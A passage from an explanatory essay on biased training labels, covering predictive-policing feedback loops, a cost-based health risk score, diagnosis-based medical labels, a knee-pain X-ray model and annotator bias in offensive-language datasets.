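where Δ = w_d × (λ_B − λ_A) and ν = 1/2 + w_r × (λ_A + λ_B) / (2Δ).

Take the same rates, 10% and 11%, and give discovered incidents 95% of the weight. Then Δ is 0.0095, ν is about 1.053, and w_r × λ_A / Δ is about 0.526. The formula gives x = 1.053 − √(1.108 − 0.526), or about 0.29. Area A gets 29% of the patrols instead of 47.6%. Other weights give these results:

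| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 95% | 29.0% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Even a small flow of reports prevents the complete runaway, and at equal weights the error is just over one percentage point. For the two Oakland neighborhoods, whose rates differ more, equal weights would send about 60% of patrols to the first instead of 56.7%. The danger in this model therefore lies mainly in crimes that police mostly find themselves.

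PredPol's own algorithm was less stable than the urn model. When Ensign and colleagues ran it for a simulated year, its forecasts based on discovered incidents varied wildly between runs, and it still seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents.

### Throwing away some of the incidents

Their remedy filters the software's input without changing the software itself. If police had a 90% chance of going to A on a given day and they discover an incident there, the developer discards the record with 90% probability. An incident they discover in B, where they had a 10% chance of going, has a 10% chance of being discarded.

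Suppose the two areas have equal crime, and 1,000 visits at these odds turn up 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps about nine from each. With the filter, the chance that a day adds a ball for A is x × λ_A × (1 − x), and for B it is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. The shared factor x × (1 − x) cancels, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A's share goes to 47.6%, matching its share of the total crime rate.

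The filter applies only to discovered incidents. The developer gives full weight to reported incidents from the area the officer did not visit, because the model would otherwise underweight them. In the PredPol simulations, filtering the data brought the forecasts close to the correct split, though they were still noisy. In the example above, the filter discards 82 of 100 records. Weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of a patrol would serve the same purpose without discarding any.

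Developers can use the filter only if the file marks which incidents police discovered, the developers know how likely a patrol was in each area, and every area gets some patrols. These conditions are demanding but practical. It is much harder to guarantee that a visit uncovers crime in proportion to the true rate and that residents report it in the same proportion. The filter corrects only for where officers go, so if officers in B overlook half of what they would record in A, it will give A two-thirds of the patrols even when both areas have equal crime.

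Residents' reports are also an unreliable measure of crime. Isaac cites a victim survey covering 1973 to 2005 in which police heard of only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, with lower reporting among non-white victims. He also cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting of household thefts. Patrols may therefore also affect how many incidents residents report, although the urn model assumes they do not. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if either kind of record does not reflect the true crime rates.

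### What happened in real cities

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police took part in a randomized experiment. Every day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests made on the two kinds of days. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

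They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. The researchers attribute this increase to the algorithm finding places with more crime, since arrests per reported crime were no higher than in the analysts' boxes. That comparison is weaker evidence if patrols also lead to more crimes being recorded, because the extra crimes would lower the number of arrests per reported crime.

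The experiment is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested. But the analysts may have had the same biases as the data, and Brantingham and colleagues say they can't judge whether the arrests themselves were biased. The study is also not a strong test of the loop, because treatment alternated from day to day and an incident discovered on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's map soon afterward. The forecasts also concerned burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which the police depend largely on victims' reports. The researchers think "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs are instead arrests or crimes that leave police more discretion.

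For a 2021 investigation, reporters at The Markup matched 5.9 million PredPol predictions with census data. The predictions were made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 American cities and counties. In at least 32 of the 38, the neighborhoods with the most predictions had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In at least 28, the neighborhoods with the fewest predictions had a higher proportion of white residents. PredPol replied that people in the targeted areas report more crime.

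Both could be true. The reporters had no independent measure of crime, so their figures show which neighborhoods the software targeted most, but not whether its predictions were wrong. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, the most-targeted neighborhoods already had more arrests per resident, which is consistent with the software reproducing existing patterns. But arrests in a predicted area were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one.

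This does not rule out a loop, because a loop requires patrols to follow the predictions, and officers may often have ignored them. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, which may be incomplete, show officers responding to fewer than 2% of the predictions. Almost no agency gave The Markup usable data on whether patrols followed them.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, comes closest to measuring how the boxes affect the record. In November 2019 a large, unnamed jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used to make its daytime maps. Officers received new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw with similar boxes they didn't see, adjusting for each location's crime history.

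| Recorded outcome | Change per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.9 | 9.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | 1.7 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, with no sign that it had moved to neighboring squares. Calls about shots fired more than doubled, perhaps because officers heard more shots or because residents called more readily with police nearby. The estimate for traffic incidents is only marginally significant, but its direction makes sense because police have to be present to notice most traffic offenses.

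The loop can thus run in either direction, since more calls about gunfire raise the next forecast and deterred burglaries lower it. In this jurisdiction, the fall in burglaries was about five times as large as the rise in gunfire calls, so the number of recorded incidents in a targeted box probably fell overall. That is good for residents, but it introduces a different error in the label because the data now understate how much crime there would be without the patrols. The forecasts here did not use traffic incidents, but in a system that did, those incidents would send patrols back to the same places.

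Jabri also found racial differences that the Los Angeles study did not. Arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people, and there was weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. These results come from one place, and Jabri had no records of where officers actually went. But Jabri did compare boxes with and without the instruction to patrol, whereas officers in Los Angeles had boxes to patrol every day, so both studies can be right.

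### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Eleven of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup in 2021 had stopped using PredPol, and Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool". The company renamed itself Geolitica that year. In a law journal, Momi lists police departments in Arizona, New Orleans, New Jersey and Santa Cruz that canceled contracts with Geolitica or Palantir, a data-analysis company.

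The practice continues under other names. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which uses data to direct patrols, and Palantir has marketed the latest version of its Gotham platform to police as a way to pinpoint likely crime locations. Spitler (2026) reports in *Fighting Pre-Crime?* that police from Argentina to Germany are still buying predictive tools. In April 2026, the National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* discussed AI for allocating resources as an option for ordinary agencies to consider. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published by the think tank R Street Institute in July 2026, describes the results of place-based prediction as mixed but transparent versions that agencies test properly as promising.

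Newer systems also use much more than crime reports. In September 2026 the technology site Techdirt relayed an investigation by 404 Media into Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass tips to local police, who stop drivers who aren't suspected of a specific crime. Police usually discover contraband in a car only by searching it. If the results of these searches go back into the analysis, nearly all of its new labels will be discovered incidents, as at the bottom of the urn table.

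## Medical records: spending, diagnosis and pain

Medical files often contain several measures of the same illness, such as a bill, a diagnosis and a blood test, so researchers can train a model on one and check it against another. This is harder with police files, which rarely contain a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police.

### A risk score trained on cost

Many American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, and commercial software helps to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital, using 2013–2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such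 tools to about 200 million people a year.

The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for the program. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asks their primary care doctor whether the program would help.

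At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If the score measured need, the two groups would be about equally sick. The count of conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses, so if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than one condition. The researchers therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, worse control of diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia.

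The tool was nevertheless well calibrated for cost, which its developers had trained it to predict. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same average cost, so an audit against that label would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

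A model can be well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues put the difference at $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 for patients with the same specific conditions. As an invented example, if each condition led to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, a prediction of $6,000 would be exactly right for a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. The two patients would get the same priority, and a more accurate model of cost would not change that.

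Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the lower spending. The researchers point to practical barriers, such as transport and job demands, and to how doctors and Black patients interact. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. In their own data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients but nearly twice as many emergency visits.

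### Training the same model on other labels

To estimate how many patients the bias affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without it. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

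This shows how large the gap was, but a better tool would probably not produce a program that is 46.5% Black. The swaps use patients' actual health, which a tool has to predict, and they never bring in a sicker White patient from below the cutoff.

The researchers' other experiment gives a more realistic estimate. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, leaving out race and changing only the label between models. The table describes the 3% of the remaining patients whom each model ranked highest.

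| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the training label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The new model captures less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, and care management programs mainly work by preventing the crises that cause avoidable costs. A developer could defend any of the three labels, and models trained on them make highly correlated predictions, so the choice might have seemed unimportant.

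Doctors' review of the scores did little to correct the problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the same patients, features and training process. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

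Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. But some improvement was expected, because the new label included health and the researchers measured bias using health conditions. The result also doesn't show that more patients benefited, which depends on the assumption behind the program that the sickest people gain the most from it.

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. For example, the hospital's researchers found the problem with the cost tool only because they could link its scores to health records.

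### What a diagnosis leaves out

A count of a patient's diagnosed chronic conditions measures health more closely than medical spending does, but it also depends on what doctors do. Most patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor who orders the right test and acts on the result.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) examined this for diabetes in *Designing equitable algorithms*. They used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which asks Americans whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes and also tests their blood, whether or not they see a doctor regularly. The researchers trained a model on data from about 18,000 adults surveyed in 2011–2018 to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index (BMI), and race or ethnicity. They compared its scores with a fuller label that counted anyone with a diagnosis or a blood test showing diabetes.

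The scores were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Unequal access to doctors may explain part of the difference. The error matters because the researchers take 1.5% as the risk above which screening usually does more good than harm. If doctors had found 70% of the cases in some group, a person with a true risk of 2% would get a score of 1.4% and miss the test that could have corrected the record.

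The model already included race as a feature, so adding it could not have solved the problem. Leaving race out causes a separate error. A race-blind model trained on the fuller label gives a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, while the actual rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%. Developers can correct this error by including race. But when the label is diagnosis, the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows that including race can make predictions of the disease worse.

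### Abnormal results without a diagnosis

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens between an abnormal blood test and a diagnosis. The researchers used UK Biobank, a British research project that took blood from every volunteer at enrollment in 2006–2010. They linked the results for 186,449 people to their medical records and looked at three conditions.

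| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a disease-range result who had no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of these, share with a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Share with a record within a year of a first abnormal result in primary care | 81% | 37% | 38% |

Lack of testing explains only part of this. Between 85% and 97% of the people without a record had another relevant test in primary care during the follow-up. For kidney disease and anemia, many had an abnormal result in their doctor's files but still had no diagnosis a year later. In the formula for how a label arises, these are cases that someone looked at but did not record as positive.

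Some of those doctors may have been right. A slightly low hemoglobin level doesn't always need a diagnosis, and doctors recorded severe anemia more often than mild anemia. A single blood test can also be misleading. When the project retested people in 2012–2013, hemoglobin was still low in only 26% of those who had low hemoglobin at enrollment and still had no record of anemia.

Jeong and colleagues then measured how the choice of label affects a model meant to find undiagnosed people. They trained models of the same type on the same features, using either recorded diagnoses or the enrollment blood tests as the label. Each model selected the 10% of undiagnosed people it ranked highest for testing. The models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with disease-range results for diabetes, 23% fewer for kidney disease and 29% fewer for anemia. For anemia, the model trained on diagnoses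 needed 15 tests to find each case, compared with 11 for the model trained on blood tests and 33 for random testing. The gap for anemia grew to 48% when only clearly low hemoglobin counted as a case, so borderline results don't account for it.

Checking the models against later diagnoses would have hidden the problem and led a developer to choose the wrong model. For anemia, the researchers compared models trained on four labels. The model that best predicted who would be diagnosed within five years was the worst of the four at identifying who had low hemoglobin at enrollment.

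The bias sometimes favored disadvantaged groups. Among people with undiagnosed anemia, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to have the condition recorded within five years, and the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than the least deprived fifth. Severity did not explain either difference. For diabetes, however, the model trained on diagnoses selected only 32% of the non-white people who had results in the diabetic range but no diagnosis, while the model trained on blood tests selected 89%.

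The diabetes blood test is a much better label than the diagnosis, but it may still overstate this group difference. It measures HbA1c, the share of hemoglobin with sugar attached, and some research finds that HbA1c is higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

### Who gets a test

UK Biobank tested everyone, but in ordinary care doctors choose whom to test, so many labels are missing. Medical statisticians call the resulting errors verification bias and have studied them since at least the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the problem for models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. Doctors base the decision to test partly on the electrocardiogram and partly on clinical information that the model doesn't receive, just as officers' searches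 depended on behavior missing from the police file.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors test too many patients for heart attack but also fail to test others who need it. Financial incentives can't easily explain both mistakes. The researchers suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. If a developer counts every untested patient as healthy, a model trained on those records will rate high-risk patients without chest pain as safer than they are.

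Strokes allow a more direct check, because later records can reveal a stroke that the emergency department missed. Philip and Ozkaya (2024) used such records in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* to study hospitals in Florida. Doctors were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

In slides from a talk, published by the hospital research network MPOG (2023), Obermeyer recommends training models on test results, such as whether a coronary artery is blocked, because a model trained on doctors' judgments learns to automate those judgments. But 98–99% of the patients in his example never had the test. To check the predictions for untested patients, researchers need other signs of a missed heart attack, or near-random differences in testing, such as those between hospital shifts.

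### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

For many medical images, the label is an expert's reading. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, object that this treats the performance of today's clinicians as the best possible. They recommend using outcomes such as death or patients' own reports as labels where possible, citing a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues on knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint gradually breaks down.

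Radiologists rate knee damage on X-rays from 0 to 4 with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. That conclusion assumes the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain.

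Pierson's team tested the assumption with data on 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each had filled in a questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 100 for pain during activities such as straightening the knee. The team trained a neural network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict this score from the image alone, and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3–16%). Among patients with the same network score, the difference was 6.1 points, so the network score accounted for 43% (33–56%). The network score also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grade did.

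X-rays therefore contain signs of pain that the grade leaves out, and these signs are more common in Black patients' knees. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists record explain 73% of the variation in the network's score, and the team could not identify what else the network was using. Even a model that reproduced the grade perfectly would have accounted for only 9% of the gap.

The grade may be a good label for structural damage even if it tracks pain poorly, since many people with visible damage have little pain. It becomes a biased label when someone uses it to decide whose pain comes from the knee. Patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule that requires both severe pain and severe damage, and 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When the network's score replaced the grade, with the same number of knees rated severe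 overall, 22% qualified. The simulation can't show whether surgery would have helped those patients.

### Is reported pain a better label?

Answering a pain questionnaire is also a behavior. Two people with identical knees may give different answers because of their mood, their other health problems or their idea of what counts as severe. If these factors differ between groups, pain reports are biased labels too.

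The design of the study limits this problem. The network predicts the average pain report for a given X-ray, so differences in how people answer can affect its score only if they are related to something in the image. They could be, because medical models can often infer traits such as race from data with no obvious sign of them, as Balagopalan and colleagues note. A network that recognized Black patients' knees and simply predicted more pain for them would also shrink the unexplained gap.

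The team found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black and non-Black patients separately, and that it still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education. These checks rule out a network that recognizes only race, but a score that combines real signs of pain with some recognition of race would still pass them.

Better evidence comes from the team's experiment on the diversity of the training data. They removed every Black patient from the training set, so the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed sets of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The team attributes the improvement to training on a more diverse group of patients, although recognition of race could explain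 some of it.

The network's score also predicted later pain. Among patients who reported the same pain at the start, those whose network score was one standard deviation worse had about 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Patients who simply tended to give high answers would already have reported more pain at the start.

The grade therefore quite certainly misses something real in the knee, but it is less certain that the missing part accounts for as much as 43% of the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the model "eliminated" the racial disparities, because more than half of the gap in pain remained. The rest could come from causes outside the knee, from damage that X-rays don't show or from differences in how people report pain. Even the model predicts an individual patient's pain poorly, since it explains only 16% of the variation in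 pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade.

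## Annotators' beliefs in labels for offensive language

Developers who want a model to recognize offensive comments pay people to read comments and label them. Those labels are usually the only evidence developers have of whether a comment is offensive, because they have no independent test like the blood test medical researchers can use to check a diagnosis.

### How a tweet becomes "offensive"

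*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used datasets of tweets. The makers of the smaller dataset searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. At least three crowdworkers then sorted each of about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the majority choice became the label. For the larger dataset, five crowdworkers sorted each of about 100,000 tweets into hateful, abusive, spam or none.

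The result depends heavily on the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feelings, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The definition alone therefore did not increase agreement.

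The answer scale affects labels too. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, points out that annotators differ more on fine-grained scales than on yes-or-no questions. Someone also has to choose the cutoff that turns a five-point rating into a yes or no.

### Higher toxicity labels for African American English

African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans, though many of them use it only sometimes or not at all. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the smaller dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The smaller dataset's more severe label, "hate speech", did not follow this pattern, and its correlation with the dialect was slightly negative.

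The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. The table gives the classifiers' false positive rates, meaning the share of tweets that a classifier put in a class out of all those the annotators had put in a different one.

| Training data | Class | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

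These errors add to any prejudice in the labels, because the annotators had not put these tweets in that class. On a separate collection of tweets, the classifiers labeled African American English "offensive" or "abusive" about twice as often as white-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a difference in the same direction for all five datasets tested.

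Commercial software had the same problem. Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that AI developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and that researchers then used it to grade the models' output. Text that Perspective wrongly flagged was lost too, and researchers could not detect the loss by grading with the same tool. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

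These results don't prove that the labels are wrong, because Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects and have no independent measure of toxicity to test this. The smaller dataset's collection method may also contribute to the results, since searching for listed words favors tweets that contain them, whatever the speaker meant.

To test the labels more directly, they had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets in three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. Workers saw the tweet alone, with its likely dialect, or with its author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings with the tweet alone, 33.1% with the dialect, and 30.1% with the race. They said it was offensive to themselves in 26.9% of ratings with the tweet alone and 18.0% with the race. The smaller drop with the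 dialect was not statistically significant.

The text of the tweets was the same each time, so it alone did not determine the label. But the extra instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in African American English. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may have followed the hint or tried not to seem prejudiced.

### Beliefs mattered more than race

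Two years later, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined the annotators themselves. In its first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearwords. They also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes: support for the freedom to use offensive speech, the belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, insistence on "correct" English, empathy and altruism. The scale for racist beliefs included the statement that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

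The table shows how some of these attitudes, and political leaning, correlated with the ratings. A dash means the researchers found no significant correlation.

| Annotator's view | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
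| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other statistically accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist annotators found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of posts in African American English. The study is therefore strong evidence that annotators' beliefs affect whether they recognize racism, but weak evidence that beliefs explain how they label dialect.

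In the second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset work, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and the difference in racism ratings was also clear for posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word. Many of these posts contained vulgar words, which the first study had excluded from its dialect examples.

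Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate African American English as more offensive than Black annotators did. They found no significant difference (0.14 standard deviations, p > 0.1), though with only about 80 Black participants in the first study, they could have missed a small one. Röttger and colleagues cite the 2019 and 2021 studies as evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic, but the 2021 study did not find this, and the 2019 study did not compare annotators by race. These results give little reason to expect that hiring more Black annotators would fix the labels on dialect. It may be worthwhile for other reasons, including that Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive (3.85 out of 5, against 3.59).

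### What a majority vote removes

Dataset makers often ask several people about each text and keep the majority's answer. This works well when annotators' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a tweet is harmless, but each annotator has a 20% chance of marking it toxic for reasons nobody else shares, such as a bad mood or a slip of the mouse. With five annotators, the chance that the majority marks it toxic is about 6%.

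Now suppose 60% of the available annotators share a prejudice and always mark harmless tweets in a certain dialect as toxic, while the other 40% never do. The table shows how often a majority of randomly chosen annotators will mislabel such a tweet.

| Annotators per tweet | Independent quirks (20% each) | Prejudice that 60% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |

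Adding annotators nearly eliminates the effect of individual quirks but increases the error from a shared prejudice. Majority voting moves the label toward what most annotators believe, so if only 40% held the prejudice, 25 annotators would mislabel the tweet just 15% of the time. Averaging the answers would keep the split at 60 to 40, which is still wrong about the tweet but shows that people disagreed.

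More sophisticated methods can have the same weakness. Since 1979, statisticians have estimated a hidden true label together with each annotator's error rates, as Xu and Jurgens recount. These models choose the values that make the observed labels most probable, where

P(labels on one text) = the sum, over possible true labels z, of P(z) × the product over annotators of P(annotator's label | z)

The model treats annotators' mistakes as independent once the true label is known. If most annotators share a prejudice that leads them to label harmless tweets toxic, the model can fit their agreement by classifying those tweets as truly toxic and the dissenting annotators as unreliable.

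### Modeling disagreement

Perspectivists hold that disagreement among annotators can be information about people, and that developers should keep and model it. They reject the assumption that every text has one correct label and that disagreement is error.

Some evidence comes from HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice of label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares pairs of annotators on disputed posts by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. If carelessness had caused the disagreements, the overlap should have been lower for pairs who disagreed. It looks as if many of them noticed the same words but had different thresholds for the labels. On disputed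 posts, models trained on the dataset matched the majority label about 70% of the time.

Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and found a move away from estimating a single hidden true label for each text. Some newer models have a shared network that reads the text and a separate output for each annotator. Others represent each annotator with an embedding, a list of numbers learned from that person's labels. A few predict the distribution of annotators' answers. To score such a prediction, researchers can add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of annotators call a post offensive and the model predicts 50%, the total is 0.2, because the shares for "offensive" and "not offensive" are each off by 0.1.

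In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested embeddings on eight datasets and found that they improved predictions of individual annotators' labels on six. A model can't predict random slips, so this is good evidence that part of the disagreement is stable. But prejudice is stable too, so predicting an annotator's labels accurately doesn't show that they reflect a legitimate point of view. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to tell a mistaken label from a subjective one.

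Evidence is mixed on whether annotators' demographics help models predict their labels. Xu and Jurgens report that adding demographics sometimes helps little, and that models given them seem to learn more about individuals than about groups. This fits the finding on race and dialect in Sap and colleagues' 2021 study. Xu and Jurgens also find that most fairness evaluations in this field report differences between groups without defining which outcome would be fair. Even if developers can predict every annotator's answer, they still have to decide whose answer to use.

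### When the reaction is the target

That decision depends on the target property. Suppose a newspaper wants to predict how its readers will react to a comment. If an annotator from that readership honestly reports being offended, the label measures the target directly, at least for one reader, and nothing in the comment's text can prove it wrong. If some readers hold racist beliefs, their reactions belong in the data, and deleting them would make the prediction worse.

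Labels can still be wrong here because the annotators may not represent the readership or may answer carelessly. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. Ratings of chatbot answers can also be unstable.

When the target is a property of the message, such as whether it is a threat, a reader's reaction is only evidence of that property. Readers may be frightened by a joke or miss a coded threat. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". This is an attempt to isolate a child if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The child might be pleased to get either message, so a perfect model of the child's reaction would miss the danger. For targets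 like this, a belief that distorts an annotator's judgment is a source of label bias, and an annotator who disagrees with all the others may be right.

Röttger and colleagues draw a related distinction between descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule. They advise dataset makers to choose one and say which they chose. But this distinction concerns the instructions, and a written rule can also miss the target. If guidelines told annotators to mark every swearword as abuse, agreement would be high, but friendly swearing would still get the wrong label.

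### Two hard cases: toxicity and reclaimed slurs

Jigsaw defined toxicity partly by how people react to a text, rather than by the text alone. A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Annotators who expect others to leave are predicting that reaction and can be wrong, so the annotators' own reactions are not the target.

Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The result shows that a judgment of rudeness is a doubtful substitute for data on who leaves. It doesn't refute the public definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, because someone can leave one discussion and stay on the site, and the people a comment insults may leave while others stay to watch. The annotation instructions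 made the labels an even weaker substitute, since annotators could mark a comment as toxic for either rudeness or its expected effect, while the public definition required both. Researchers who collect reaction labels therefore need to specify whose reaction the labels record, and how far annotators are reporting their own.

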